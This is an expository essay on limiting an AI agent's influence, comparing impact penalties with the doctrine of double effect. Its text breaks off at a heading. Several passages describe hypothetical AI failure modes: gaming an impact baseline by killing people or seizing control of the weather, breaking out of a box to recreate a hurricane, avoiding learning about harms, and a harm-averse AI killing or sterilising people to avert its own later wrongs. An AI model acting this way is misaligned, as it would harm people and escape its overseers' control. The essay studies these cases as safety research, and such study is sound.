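# Intended and merely foreseen side effects as a basis for limiting an AI agent's influence

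## Why every action has large effects, and what it means to aim at one

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses and carries out actions to achieve a goal. One proposal for keeping such agents safe is to limit what they aim at. The designers name parts of the world that the agent may not try to influence, but accept that it will change them anyway, by accident or as a by-product. This distinction between intended effects and side effects comes from moral philosophy, where the doctrine of double effect permits people to cause some harms as side effects but not as ends or means. The main alternative to the proposal is to limit how much the agent changes the world, whatever it aims at.

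People would like an agent that does its task and otherwise leaves the world alone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes this a rule. An agent should minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and tailor its actions narrowly to the objective. If a user asks for a tidier inbox, OpenAI wants the agent to archive old promotional emails, which the user can recover, rather than delete them. The side effects it lists include spending money, deleting files, and even producing any text at all, since that "may technically consume the user's time and money".

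On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind discussed the familiar example of a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and converts the Earth into paperclips. Krakovna argued that human values are complicated and that it is difficult to specify exactly what people want. A general heuristic such as "low impact" might be easier to capture, and it would at least rule out converting the Earth into paperclips. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives a reason for making an agent disturb less of everything instead of listing the things it must leave undisturbed. Such a list would be complicated and full of value judgments, and a more capable agent might gain the power to affect something that nobody had listed.

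### Small disturbances that grow

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that any action changes the world in a vast number of ways at the level of atoms, although most of these changes are insignificant. Arbital gives the example of a twitching thumb, whose gravitational effect eventually reaches atoms on the far side of the galaxy. Many such disturbances grow, so a designer can't simply set a threshold and ignore every change that starts below it.

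Weather is the standard example. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that, in simplified models of atmospheric convection, extremely small changes in the starting numbers could lead to drastically different outcomes. This is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions, or more popularly the butterfly effect. According to the lecture notes *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026), Lorenz never used the popular name. His own image was a sea gull, and the butterfly came from a title that someone else gave to his talk. The notes also warn against taking the image literally, since no butterfly produces a storm by itself. The atmosphere amplifies small differences so strongly that, beyond some point in the future, nobody can predict which storms will occur where.

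*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared runs of physics-based atmospheric models that started from almost identical conditions. The smallest differences in the winds grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, and shrinking them further brought diminishing returns. Individual disturbances vary, and *Growth of small localized perturbations in Surface Quasi-Geostrophic turbulence* (Valadão, Cencini and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a simplified model of turbulence, a small local disturbance can lose energy at first. Researchers still debate how much the butterfly effect matters in practice. But the objection requires only that a small push to the air today will sooner or later rearrange the weather.

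Human lives are just as sensitive. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) traces the consequences of driving to the supermarket for milk. The drive slightly delays or speeds up many other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A shift of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child exists. The paper estimates that an action that affects 700,000 days of people's lives, however slightly, has probably altered a conception. One drive may fall short of that, but a small change to someone's day plausibly affects the days after it too. The new person then meets people, has children and gets into car accidents that would not otherwise have happened, while other accidents are averted. Over time, the drive may cause and avert thousands of fatal accidents, perhaps millions.

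MacAskill and Mogensen consider chaos theory a distraction here. Systems that are not chaotic can also be sensitive to small changes, and chaotic systems are often disordered in detail but orderly at large scale. A small disturbance can change a town's weather on a given day, but it barely changes the climate or the number of storms in a year. They make the ethical argument that anyone who thinks the reasons against doing harm outweigh the reasons to benefit people should, absurdly, try to do as little as possible. A limit on an agent's effects pushes it toward inaction in much the same way.

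### A penalty that no longer guides choice

Designers usually express a limit on effects as an impact measure, a numerical score of how much an action changes the world, which they subtract from the agent's reward. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, for example, look for a score that keeps the world not too dissimilar from one in which nobody had switched the AI on. The crudest score is a count. Let $V(a)$ be how well action $a$ does the task, let $N(a)$ be the number of variables in the world that take a different value because of $a$, and let $\lambda$ set how heavily the count weighs. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

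$$V(a) - \lambda N(a).$$

If each action affected only a few variables, this formula would favour ways of doing the task that have fewer effects. But if every action eventually affects all $M$ variables, the agent subtracts the same penalty, $\lambda M$, from every option and ranks the options by $V$ alone. As Arbital notes, the agent then behaves as if it had no penalty.

Measuring the count against a world in which the agent does nothing would not make the agent prefer a gentle method to a violent one, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Doing nothing then has no penalty, and every other action has a penalty of $\lambda M$. If $\lambda M$ exceeds the value of the task, the agent never acts. Otherwise, it uses whichever method scores best on $V$, since every method has the same penalty.

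Measuring distances instead of counting has a similar problem. One could add up how far each air molecule ends up from where it would otherwise have been, but in a chaotic system the molecules end up far away after any action. The agent therefore gets no extra penalty for moving them in a way that suits its goal. Arbital calls this problem "permissiveness inside chaotic systems".

The failure may also appear only later in training. Early on, an agent may have a crude model of the world in which its actions affect only a few things, so the penalty works and the agent looks careful. Once its model improves enough to include the sensitivity of the atmosphere, every option carries the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer restrains the agent. Existing weather models suggest how this could happen. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models do not reproduce the butterfly effect.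 Tiny disturbances grow slowly in these models, at a rate that does not depend on their size. A version of the Pangu-Weather model that steps forward one hour at a time, instead of 24, came much closer to reproducing the effect. An agent that planned with the 24-hour version would presumably underestimate the effects of its own small disturbances. Switching to the hourly version would raise its impact scores even though nothing in the world had changed.

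### Three ways to run a cooling system

Daniel Filan (2019), in *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods*, turned Arbital's remarks into an example. An agent must cool a data centre. It can idle. It can cool the building normally, which stirs the air and so causes some hurricanes and prevents others. Or it can engulf industrial countries in hurricanes, which destroys their ability to emit the greenhouse gases that warm the planet and make the cooling harder. The total number of hurricanes is the same under both methods of cooling. Filan holds that the agent should cool the building normally, and probably no one would disagree. In his version, the hurricanes from normal cooling hit empty land of little economic value. The example becomes harder if they hit at random and some strike towns.

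Because the number of hurricanes is fixed, counting them can't distinguish normal cooling from an attack. In a companion case, Filan lets the agent bring on an ice age, which a designer could detect by ignoring single molecules and looking at averages over whole regions, because an ice age changes those averages. A score for damage to people and industry would separate normal cooling from a hurricane attack, but then somebody has to tell the agent what counts as damage, and low impact was attractive because it seemed to make that unnecessary.

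According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), no intelligence, however great, can predict the weather more than about ten days ahead, so an agent could not cause a hurricane next year by giving the air one well-chosen push. People can still control the weather in part, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjust what they do every day as the uncertainty grows. An agent that aimed hurricanes would have to keep watching and correcting in the same way, with far more power over the atmosphere than cloud seeding gives. The hurricane example is simplified, but it is useful because it holds the amount of disturbance fixed while the agent's reasons vary.

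### Aiming at an effect and merely having it

An *intended effect* is one the agent aims at, either as its goal or as a means to its goal. The cool building is an intended effect because it is the goal. When the agent sends hurricanes at factories, the storms and the ruined factories are also intended effects, because they are means to that goal. Ruining the factories cuts emissions, which cools the climate and makes the building easier to cool, so the plan fails if the storms miss.

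A *foreseen side effect* is an effect the agent expects from its action but does not aim at. Normal cooling raises the electricity bill and warms the air outside the building. The agent may well predict both effects, but neither helps it cool the building. An *unforeseen effect* is one the agent causes without predicting it, such as a hurricane that hits one particular town eight months later because the fans were running.

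Whether a side effect counts as foreseen can depend on how specifically we describe it. Stuart Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) considers an AI that suspects its action will move a hurricane but has no idea where the hurricane will go. The AI foresees that a hurricane will move, but not that it will hit a particular town.

*Steering* means choosing actions because of where they push some part of the world. An *incidental perturbation* is a change the agent causes that played no part in its choice of action. The agent that cools normally, without considering the weather, perturbs the whole atmosphere without steering it. We might not be able to distinguish this agent from the one that aims storms by looking at where they fell, since normal cooling could happen to send a hurricane to the same industrial port on the same day. But if the factories moved to another coast,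 the steering agent would redirect its storms, while the other would keep running its fans as before.

The distinction is less clear in other cases. Suppose the agent foresees that people in the street will hear its pumps, so it picks a quieter model. The remaining noise is a side effect, because the agent has no use for it. But noise influenced the choice, so in that sense the agent has steered the noise level downward. A strict ban on steering would forbid some considerate behaviour as well as the steering of hurricanes.

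The distinction between intended effects and side effects applies to people as well as to weather. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that cooks breakfast for Charlie, a fickle voter whose vote will decide an election. Charlie will vote for Alice after eating apricots and for Bob after eating biscuits, but would enjoy the biscuits more. They think the AI should make the biscuits. If it makes them because Charlie likes them, Bob's victory is a side effect, foreseen or not, but if it makes them because Bob will win, it is using breakfast to steer the election. Filan is uneasy even about the first case, because an agent free to decide many such close outcomes could exert a good deal of selection pressure on the world.

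A limit on aims, if it worked, would let the agent try to influence the building's temperature but not the weather, and would permit normal cooling even if it moved many storms. A limit on effects has trouble separating these cases and may even lead an agent to try to control the weather. Arbital describes an agent that sets up a weather-control system so that at least its later actions will not disturb the weather.

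The hurricanes give some reason to hope so. A storm that moves at random is about as likely to spare a town as to strike one, so normal cooling leaves everyone's prospects roughly unchanged, whereas an agent that picks targets makes those targets reliably worse off. MacAskill and Mogensen make a similar assumption about the drive to the supermarket, that its distant consequences give nobody more reason to expect harm than benefit. But many side effects do not even out. If the data centre empties hot water into a small river, an agent that ignores the river because it is not part of its aims will kill the fish every time.

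## Limiting effects whatever the agent aims at

An impact measure would detect the effect of the hot water on the river, because designers apply it by comparing a river of dead fish with a river of live ones. They don't need to know whether the agent wanted the fish dead, disregarded them or never knew they were there. Limiting effects requires no theory of the agent's mind, which is a large advantage when the agent is a program that nobody fully understands.

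A limit on all of an agent's effects also covers a disaster that the agent foresaw but did not aim at. Suppose an agent that runs a paperclip factory knows that its waste will poison a town's water. A limit on aims alone would excuse the resulting deaths because they were not part of the agent's plan, and most people would think that a poor excuse.

A general limit could make badly specified goals safer in cases besides the paperclip machine. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a request to filter spam from one account is compatible with shutting down the whole internet, and a request to cure one person's cancer is compatible with killing the patient. A penalty on impact should discourage both plans.

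### The penalty and the baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein subtract a weighted penalty from the score for the task, as the simple count of changed variables did:

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is the task score, $R$ is the impact and $\mu$ is its weight. They put a ceiling on $u$ but none on $R$, so that no success, however great, can pay for an unlimited impact. An agent might get credit for its first thousand paperclips, for instance, and nothing for any more.

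Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline a world in which nobody switched the AI on. To define it, they imagine that the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ stand for the signal getting through and $\neg X$ for the gas blocking it. The AI forecasts the world given $X$ and given $\neg X$, and $R$ measures how far apart the two forecasts are.

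Measuring impact against a baseline can itself encourage bad behaviour. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the world's death rate where it would have been without the cure. In another, two AIs share a task, and either would take over if the other stopped. Each concludes that it has almost no impact, because the other would have done the work if it had done nothing, however much the two change together. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but they call this a patch for one problem and can't promise that there are no other problems.

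The weight $\mu$ is hard to set. People could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI acts, but a single reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to being dangerous. There may be no safe value, since even the news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy and the later development of AI.

Some tasks are also worth doing only because their effects are large. A low-impact AI would refuse to deflect an asteroid from the Earth, for example. Armstrong and Levinstein propose giving the job to two AIs, each of which works out one coordinate for aiming a laser and cares only about the case where the other AI is off. In that case the laser misses, so each AI can give the right coordinate and still count as low-impact. When both are on, the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

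### Counting only changes that the agent can predict

Butterfly effects would make $R$ enormous for every action if $R$ compared the worlds themselves. Because it compares forecasts, many of these effects drop out. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by a list of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on the whole list count as the same. If $V_w$ is the set of values that the variables take in world $w$, one version of the penalty is

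$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

Suppose an agent's cooling fans stir the air in a hall where a machine is about to draw one of 100 numbered balls. Running the fans will almost certainly change which ball comes up. But each ball's probability is 0.01 with or without the fans, so if the list contains only the winning number, $R$ is zero. If the agent instead rigs the machine to produce ball 7, that ball's probability rises to 1 and $R$ is 0.99.

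In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong has the AI make both forecasts before comparing them, because an AI that estimated the difference directly would find a 99 per cent chance that the fans changed the winning ball, and the penalty would be large again.

Park's *Causation Beyond Manipulation* describes the philosophical distinction behind this, between depending on an earlier event and being made more probable by it. A tornado can depend on a butterfly in the distant past, in that it would probably not have occurred if the butterfly had kept still and everything else had been the same, even if the butterfly did not make the tornado any more probable. A penalty based on forecasts counts only changes in probability, not this kind of dependence.

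The maximum in the formula is a weak test, though, because with a long list of variables, every combination of values may be very improbable whatever the agent does. An agent could then move all the probability from one set of a million combinations to another without changing the probability of any one combination by more than a millionth. Adding up the differences, as *The mathematics of reduced impact* does in one version, would reveal the change. Armstrong and Levinstein also allow for softer versions of their formula.

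Arbital's more basic objection is that the rule confuses the agent's knowledge of the world with the world itself. The rule could allow an agent to release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Suppose the poison will kill about 100 of a city's 100,000 people. If the penalty is calculated separately for each resident, it reflects only a 0.1 percentage point rise in that person's risk of death. If it also covers the city's total deaths, the agent can predict the change well and the penalty can be large. The objection therefore defeats a rule that ignores victims the agent can't identify, but not every rule about predictable effects.

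Someone still has to put the right totals on the list. Armstrong and Levinstein also consider using many different utility functions, which give numerical scores for how good an outcome is, and checking that switching the AI on barely changes any expected score. They would like the functions to cover more or less everything people care about. That would catch the poison, but choosing those functions brings back much of the work of specifying human values.

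Another weakness is that the agent calculates the penalty from its own forecasts. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about what would happen if the agent modified the part of itself that makes the forecasts. Even without tampering, an agent that is penalized only for effects it can predict may have a reason not to test its waste for poison.

### Counting lost options

A different repair measures what an agent can still bring about after it acts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines how reachable a state $y$ is from a state $x$ as

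$$R_\gamma(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes slow routes count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state the agent can certainly reach in two steps scores 0.81, and one it can never reach scores 0. The penalty is the average amount by which states are less reachable than they would be under the baseline. Moving a chair adds only a small penalty because the agent can move it back, while breaking a vase adds a larger one because the agent can no longer reach any state with an intact vase.

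This helps with butterfly effects because an agent can rearrange the air without losing the ability to do anything people care about. But the definition fails if a state includes the position of every molecule. The agent can't restore an exact arrangement of air whether or not it has broken the vase, so breaking it adds almost nothing to the penalty. The paper also defines a softer version that gives credit for reaching states similar to the target. The designers then have to choose a measure of similarity that ignores displaced air but not broken vases.

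Attainable utility preservation, a method that Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, replaces states with a list of extra goals. For each goal $i$, let $Q_i(a)$ be how well the agent could pursue that goal after action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. A simple form of the penalty is

$$\sum_i \left|Q_i(a) - Q_i(\varnothing)\right|.$$

If an action raises the score the agent could attain on one goal from 5 to 9 and lowers the score it could attain on another from 5 to 3, the penalty is 4 + 2 = 6. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that suddenly becomes much better at pursuing many goals has probably acquired power. The penalty is useful against an agent that seizes factories but less useful for protecting the river, because it counts the dead fish only if some goal on the list depends on fish. Goals picked at random from all possible goals would mostly concern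 things such as the arrangement of air molecules, so again a person has to choose which goals to include.

### Giving the agent a coarser model

Designers could instead give the agent a model of the world too coarse to contain butterfly effects. If it can't represent single molecules, it can't distinguish states that differ only in the position of the air, much as people can't. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's difficulty in predicting chaotic events keeps its two forecasts close together, which helps to separate its small accidental impacts from large deliberate ones.

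An agent with a coarse model loses useful abilities along with the troublesome ones. A model that leaves out the composition of the air also leaves out poisonous gas in a room, and a model that can't trace the distant results of an action is of little use in medicine or economic policy. If designers kept a detailed model for planning and used the coarse one only for the penalty, the agent could plan harms that the penalty would miss.

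### Krakovna's dilemma

Victoria Krakovna has described a dilemma over whether the penalty should include butterfly effects. If it does, no action has a low impact. If it exempts them, the agent may have an incentive to cause them on purpose to get what it wants without penalty. People deal with this problem by holding one another responsible only for effects that are easy to predict, but a very capable AI might be able to exploit effects that no person could.

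The exemption does less damage if it covers only what the agent can't predict. An agent that causes a storm on purpose has to expect the storm, so its forecasts with and without that action differ, and the penalty applies. The agent can avoid the penalty if the designers exempt a whole category, such as anything that happens through the weather, or measure impact with a model weaker than the one the agent plans with.

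As the agent gets better at prediction, though, the penalty again applies to its accidental effects. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* imagined an AI in a sealed box that answers "yes" to a question. The answer makes the reader sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out and destroys Florida as a hurricane would, as closely as it can, so that the world matches the baseline.

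Another commenter thought the worry exaggerated. The commenter argued that in many chaotic systems with many random inputs, a small disturbance doesn't change the spread of possible outcomes. Even for an omniscient forecaster, what someone does today doesn't noticeably change the odds of a coin toss tomorrow. If that's right, and if weather forecasts can't reach much beyond ten days, a penalty on predictable changes may still work despite the agent's effects on the weather. It would be less likely to work where the agent can predict its influence further ahead, perhaps among people whose habits it knows well. There, a limit on effects penalizes an agent as much for an unintended change it foresaw as for one it arranged.

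### The same argument about people

James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) argues against consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make actions right or wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) outline the first steps of the argument. Actions that change who will exist, and actions that lead to them, usually have massive consequences that nobody can trace. Many of the most important things people do are of this kind, as are many that seem trivial. The consequences we can foresee are therefore "a drop in the ocean". Lenman then argues that we have no idea what reasons consequentialism gives us. Since he holds that an adequate moral theory must be able to guide us, he concludes that consequentialism isn't adequate.

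A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, rejects each step. Its main point is that huge unseen stakes don't undermine an ordinary judgment about expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the unseen harms and benefits are equally likely under either option, the foreseeable difference still determines which option has the higher expected value. The reply adds that unseen consequences matter in principle, whether or not we can track them.

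Lenman advises people to ordinarily disregard effects that even a conscientious person couldn't foresee. This is close to a limit on predictable effects, and MacAskill and Mogensen object that there is no sensible way to draw the line. "Foreseeable" can't mean certain, because that would permit reckless endangerment. It also can't mean above a fixed probability. Suppose that pressing a button brings a modest benefit, but the probability that it kills someone is just below the threshold. If you then learn that it would kill a million people rather than one, with the same probability, you should surely think again, yet you would still press the button under the fixed threshold. They conclude that people have to weigh a harm's probability together with its seriousness, which would also be sound advice for anyone designing an impact measure.

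Their own Paralysis Argument turns the problem against people who reject consequentialism. It has five premises:

1. Almost any action causes many harms and benefits by routes that nobody can foresee.
2. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing the same harm.
3. The reasons against doing harm are also stronger than the reasons for conferring an equal benefit.
4. Conferring a benefit has no comparable advantage over allowing one. If you could save one person with a vial of medicine or let someone else save five with it, you should hand over the vial.
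5. You have no more reason to expect the unforeseen harms, or the unforeseen benefits, if you act than if you sit still.

It follows that you should try to do as little as possible. Suppose causing a death counts as −10, allowing a death as −1, and saving a life or letting it be saved as +1. These weights are invented, but they fit the premises. If a drive to the supermarket causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000, it scores −9,000. If you stay at home, the same numbers of people may die and survive, but you merely allow it, so the score is zero, and the benefit of buying groceries is too small to make up the difference.

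MacAskill and Mogensen consider six objections to the argument. One is that you don't do harm if it comes about through other people's free choices, but a dealer who sells weapons to a brutal dictator seems to share in the killing. Another is that the causes are too tangled for you to count as doing harm. They reply with the example of a magician's box that contains millions of unknown mechanisms and has a button that will leave someone in the front row dead. Pressing the button is still plainly killing. They are less sure that sitting still always counts as merely allowing harm, since someone who falls on another person and doesn't get up may suffocate them.

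The objection most relevant to machines is that the drive does not raise anyone's risk. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of an ambulance whose on-board AI disables the brakes whenever running over a pedestrian will save more than one patient inside. They think it would be wrong for the town to use this ambulance, even though it may make everyone in town safer.

Unruh defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm, but also holds a principle that would block the argument. When behaviour raises nobody's risk of harm beforehand, Unruh argues, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The principle permits the drive for the same reason that the penalty on forecasts permits the fans near the lottery machine. It may also permit buying the ambulance, though one pedestrian's risk has risen sharply by the time the AI disables the brakes.

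MacAskill and Mogensen think that actions aimed at improving the very long-term future, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, can avoid this problem because they have long-term benefits to weigh against the long-term harms. But only such actions avoid it, so a person would have to devote their whole life to them.

### Whether only intended harm is forbidden

One could answer the Paralysis Argument by saying that morality forbids only intended harm. People who drive to the supermarket don't intend to kill anyone, so the distant deaths would be no objection to driving there. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss six replies, but not this one. They mention intending a harm only as one of the things that could make an outcome morally worse.

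Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, makes a similar argument from butterfly effects and does consider the reply. Nye notes that a surgeon who takes a healthy person's organs to save five patients needs only the organs, and could be glad if the donor somehow survived. Taken literally, then, a rule against intended harm permits the operation. A looser rule, which forbids intending an effect on someone's body that ends up harming them, prohibits the operation but still lets a driver run over one trapped person to reach five who are drowning. Nye finds this about as abhorrent as permitting the operation.

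In another of Nye's cases, you can save five patients either by killing one person for their organs or by running over four people who are trapped on the road to the medicine. If only intended harm is forbidden, you should run over the four. The only gain is that you avoid a bad intention, which Nye calls a "preposterously narcissistic justification" for killing three more people.

These cases are a convincing argument against a rule that forbids only intended harm, but few people hold such a rule. Nye acknowledges that Warren Quinn and Jeff McMahan, who think intended harm is harder to justify than foreseen harm, also forbid some foreseen harm. The doctrine of double effect requires a foreseen harm to be in proportion to the good achieved. The driver in Nye's case also knows that four people will die who would otherwise live, whereas someone going out for milk has no reason to expect the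 trip to cause more deaths than it prevents.

Nye argues that distance and anonymity make no difference, so sending robots after four strangers picked from a database would be no better than shooting one person yourself. That seems right, but sending the robots still makes more deaths certain. Rules could forbid both intended harm and actions that raise people's risk of harm without a very good reason, and still allow you to go to the supermarket.

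### What a harm-averse machine might do

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers a powerful AI built on principles like those in the Paralysis Argument. Deontological moral theories rest on duties and prohibitions and don't judge an action only by its results. D'Alessandro argues that the weight they put on avoiding harm, which makes them look like a promising basis for safe AI, could also make such an AI dangerous. If harms count for much more than benefits, the best course may be to have as little effect on the future as possible, and the surest way to prevent harm is for nobody to exist who could cause or suffer it.

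An AI that reached this conclusion might switch itself off. But people would probably replace an AI that kept refusing their requests, and the AI might consider itself responsible for its replacement or a later version of itself. Suppose it expects people to use it to settle other galaxies or to create vast numbers of digital minds, all of whom would suffer some harm. D'Alessandro suggests that if it wants to minimise the wrongs it will ever commit, it could decide to kill or disable about $10^{10}$ people now to avoid helping to create $10^{23}$ or more later. An AI that refused to kill might sterilise people instead, or persuade them to stop having children.

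This assumes that the AI regards creating a person as harming them, and that it would commit one wrong now to avoid committing more later, which many deontologists would forbid. D'Alessandro also thinks Unruh's answer to the Paralysis Argument is correct, so the danger comes from an AI that follows a cruder principle. Still, the reasoning resembles that of Arbital's agent, which takes control of the weather so that its later actions won't disturb it. In both cases, a rule meant to keep the agent's effects small gives it a reason to take control of whatever would make them grow.

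Adding an absolute ban on serious harm doesn't easily fix this. D'Alessandro points out that nearly every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on any such chance would leave the AI unable to act. A ban on chances above some threshold would let it act but give it no way to choose between two forbidden options. If it had to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, the ban alone would give it no reason to prefer the thousand deaths.

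## The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect forbids people to cause certain serious harms as a goal or as a means to a goal. They must weigh harms they merely foresee and reduce them where they can, but the doctrine does not ban every action that might cause serious harm. Catholic moral theologians developed it mainly for questions about killing in self-defence, war and medicine.

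### From self-defence to four conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of self-defence. Augustine had taught that a private person may not kill even in self-defence, because the motive is always some excess of self-love. Aquinas held instead that one act can have two effects, in this case saving the defender and killing the attacker, and that the defender may intend only the first. He added that a defender who uses more force than the danger calls for acts unlawfully, even with a good intention.

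On one reading of this passage, Aquinas forbids people to make killing their goal, since that would lead them to use more violence than self-defence requires. Suppose a man attacks you with a knife and your first blow knocks him out. You can stop there if you were trying to stay alive, but if you were trying to kill him, you would have to keep attacking him while he is unconscious.

In 1949 the theologian Joseph Mangan set out four conditions for an action that will have both a good effect and a bad one. The action has to meet all of them at once:

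1. The action in itself is good, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The person has a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine with two bomber pilots. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009) uses a version in which both pilots fight on the just side of a war and bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. The explosion destroys both buildings and kills the children, and the two raids would look the same to someone watching from the ground. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and knows that the explosion will also destroy the hospital. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy into surrender, and he bombs the facility only because that is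 the best way to make an explosion big enough to demolish the hospital.

Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* describes the history behind the example. In June 1940, Britain ordered its pilots to identify and aim at particular targets. By November, their orders were to aim at the centre of a city, and at its built-up areas rather than its dockyards or aircraft factories.

Murphy (2013), in *The Principle of Double Effect*, explains that "the action in itself", in Mangan's first condition, means the type of act rather than the bare physical movement, because pressing a button has no moral quality until we know what the person is doing by pressing it. Murphy gives rape and sexual trafficking as examples of types that are wrong whatever the purpose. The doctrine doesn't list the forbidden types, so people who use it have to get them from the rest of their morality. Attacking a military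 target in a just war is presumably not one of them, so the tactical bomber meets the first condition. Whether the terror bomber meets it depends on whether we call his act "bombing a facility" or "massacring children", but he fails the next two conditions either way.

The tactical bomber meets the condition about intention because he did not choose the raid in order to kill children. Similarly, in an example from Alison Hills, a shopper who drives to buy food does not do so in order to wear down the car's tyres. Murphy warns against treating "intend" as another word for "want". The terror bomber may hate what he is doing and wish he could end the war another way, but he still intends the deaths because they are part of what he has set out to do. If intention covered only a person's final goal, anyone with a good enough goal could use any means.

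Mangan's third condition is that the bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The terror bomber plans to kill children so that fear will make the enemy surrender, and his plan fails if the children survive. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* recounts Jonathan Bennett's objection that he needs them only to look dead until the surrender, which is an instance of the closeness problem. The tactical bomber plans to weaken the enemy's army by destroying a facility, and his plan would work just as well if the hospital beside it were empty. This condition nearly repeats the second, since people ordinarily intend their means, but one can be met without the other if the tactical bomber is wrong about the war. Suppose the facility turns out to be useless and the enemy surrenders out of grief for the children. The deaths then produced the victory, although he never planned it that way.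 It would be odd to condemn him for that, so the condition makes most sense as a test of his plan rather than of what actually caused the victory.

A tactical bomber who meets the other three conditions must still meet the requirement of proportion. If the facility stores spare boots and the raid kills two hundred children, the bomber has done something terrible without intending to harm anyone.

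### What the tactical bomber still owes the children

Under the doctrine of double effect, a harm can be impermissible even if nobody intended it. Critics often take the doctrine to permit any unintended harm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists first among the common misreadings. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones may intend only to relieve the pain, but no defender of the doctrine would excuse the doctor.

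Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who cause a harm as a side effect must also try to minimize it, and must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to do so. For the pilot, this might mean flying low enough to aim accurately, where anti-aircraft guns can reach him. The customary rules of war, as the International Committee of the Red Cross sets them out, also require an attacker to warn civilians in advance unless circumstances don't permit it. Philosophers' descriptions of the tactical bomber don't mention a warning or explain why one was impossible, so they don't give enough information to show that the raid was permissible.

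An action that meets every condition can still be wrong for an unrelated reason. *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives the example of a company that makes a rubella vaccine, knowing that a few patients will die of side effects. Under the doctrine, the company does no wrong in causing those deaths if the benefit to public health is large enough, but it could still be guilty of exploiting its staff.

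The doctrine differs from a simple limit on aims because it includes a duty to minimize harm. A pilot who picks a smaller bomb to spare the children's ward is steering, like the agent that picks a quieter pump. The doctrine requires this kind of steering and forbids only steering toward the harm. An agent that followed it would have to look for an easy way to keep the fish in the river alive.

The doctrine allows some intended harm. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and a dentist may prod a tooth to find out where it hurts. But traditional Catholic applications of the doctrine absolutely prohibit killing an innocent person as a means. In looser, secular versions, a reason strong enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not be strong enough to justify the same harm as a means. In a hypothetical raid, saving a thousand lives might justify fifty unintended deaths but not fifty intended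 ones.

### Why aims might matter

Thomas Nagel defended the doctrine by arguing that to aim at an evil is to let it guide you. Someone who merely foresees a death can be glad if it doesn't happen, but someone who aims at it has to want it to happen and try again if the first attempt fails. The badness of a death ought to move people to avoid it instead. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* defends a related view, that people have a closer relation to the effects they intend than to the side effects they foresee. It doesn't offer one explanation for every case, because a murderer, a liar and a coach who sets out to embarrass an opponent may each act wrongly for a different reason.

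This explains what is ugly about the terror bomber, but the children might reply that his state of mind is no concern of theirs. Another defence is that the terror bomber uses the children, since he gets his victory through what happens to them, while the tactical bomber would lose nothing if the hospital were somewhere else. Warren Quinn, who rewrote the doctrine around this idea, thought that people's rights depend partly on the intentions of those who threaten them. As McMahan explains this view, a right not to be harmed protects more strongly against intended harm than against foreseen harm, so the terror bomber wrongs the children more seriously than the tactical bomber does, although both kill them.

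McMahan also points out that without the doctrine, people would lose the traditional way of distinguishing terrorists from soldiers in a just war. Both kill innocent people, but on the traditional view only the terrorists do so intentionally. Anyone who rejects this explanation has to become a pacifist, accept terrorism or find another way to distinguish the two.

Many philosophers now think the doctrine is unnecessary. McMahan, who was an editor of the journal *Ethics* from 2000 to 2007, recalls papers by junior philosophers that dismissed double effect in a footnote, and he suspects that it has become a minority view in the profession. Di Nucci tested experimentally whether people share the judgment about the bombers and found no evidence that they do, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it widely affirmed.

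### Thomson and Scanlon

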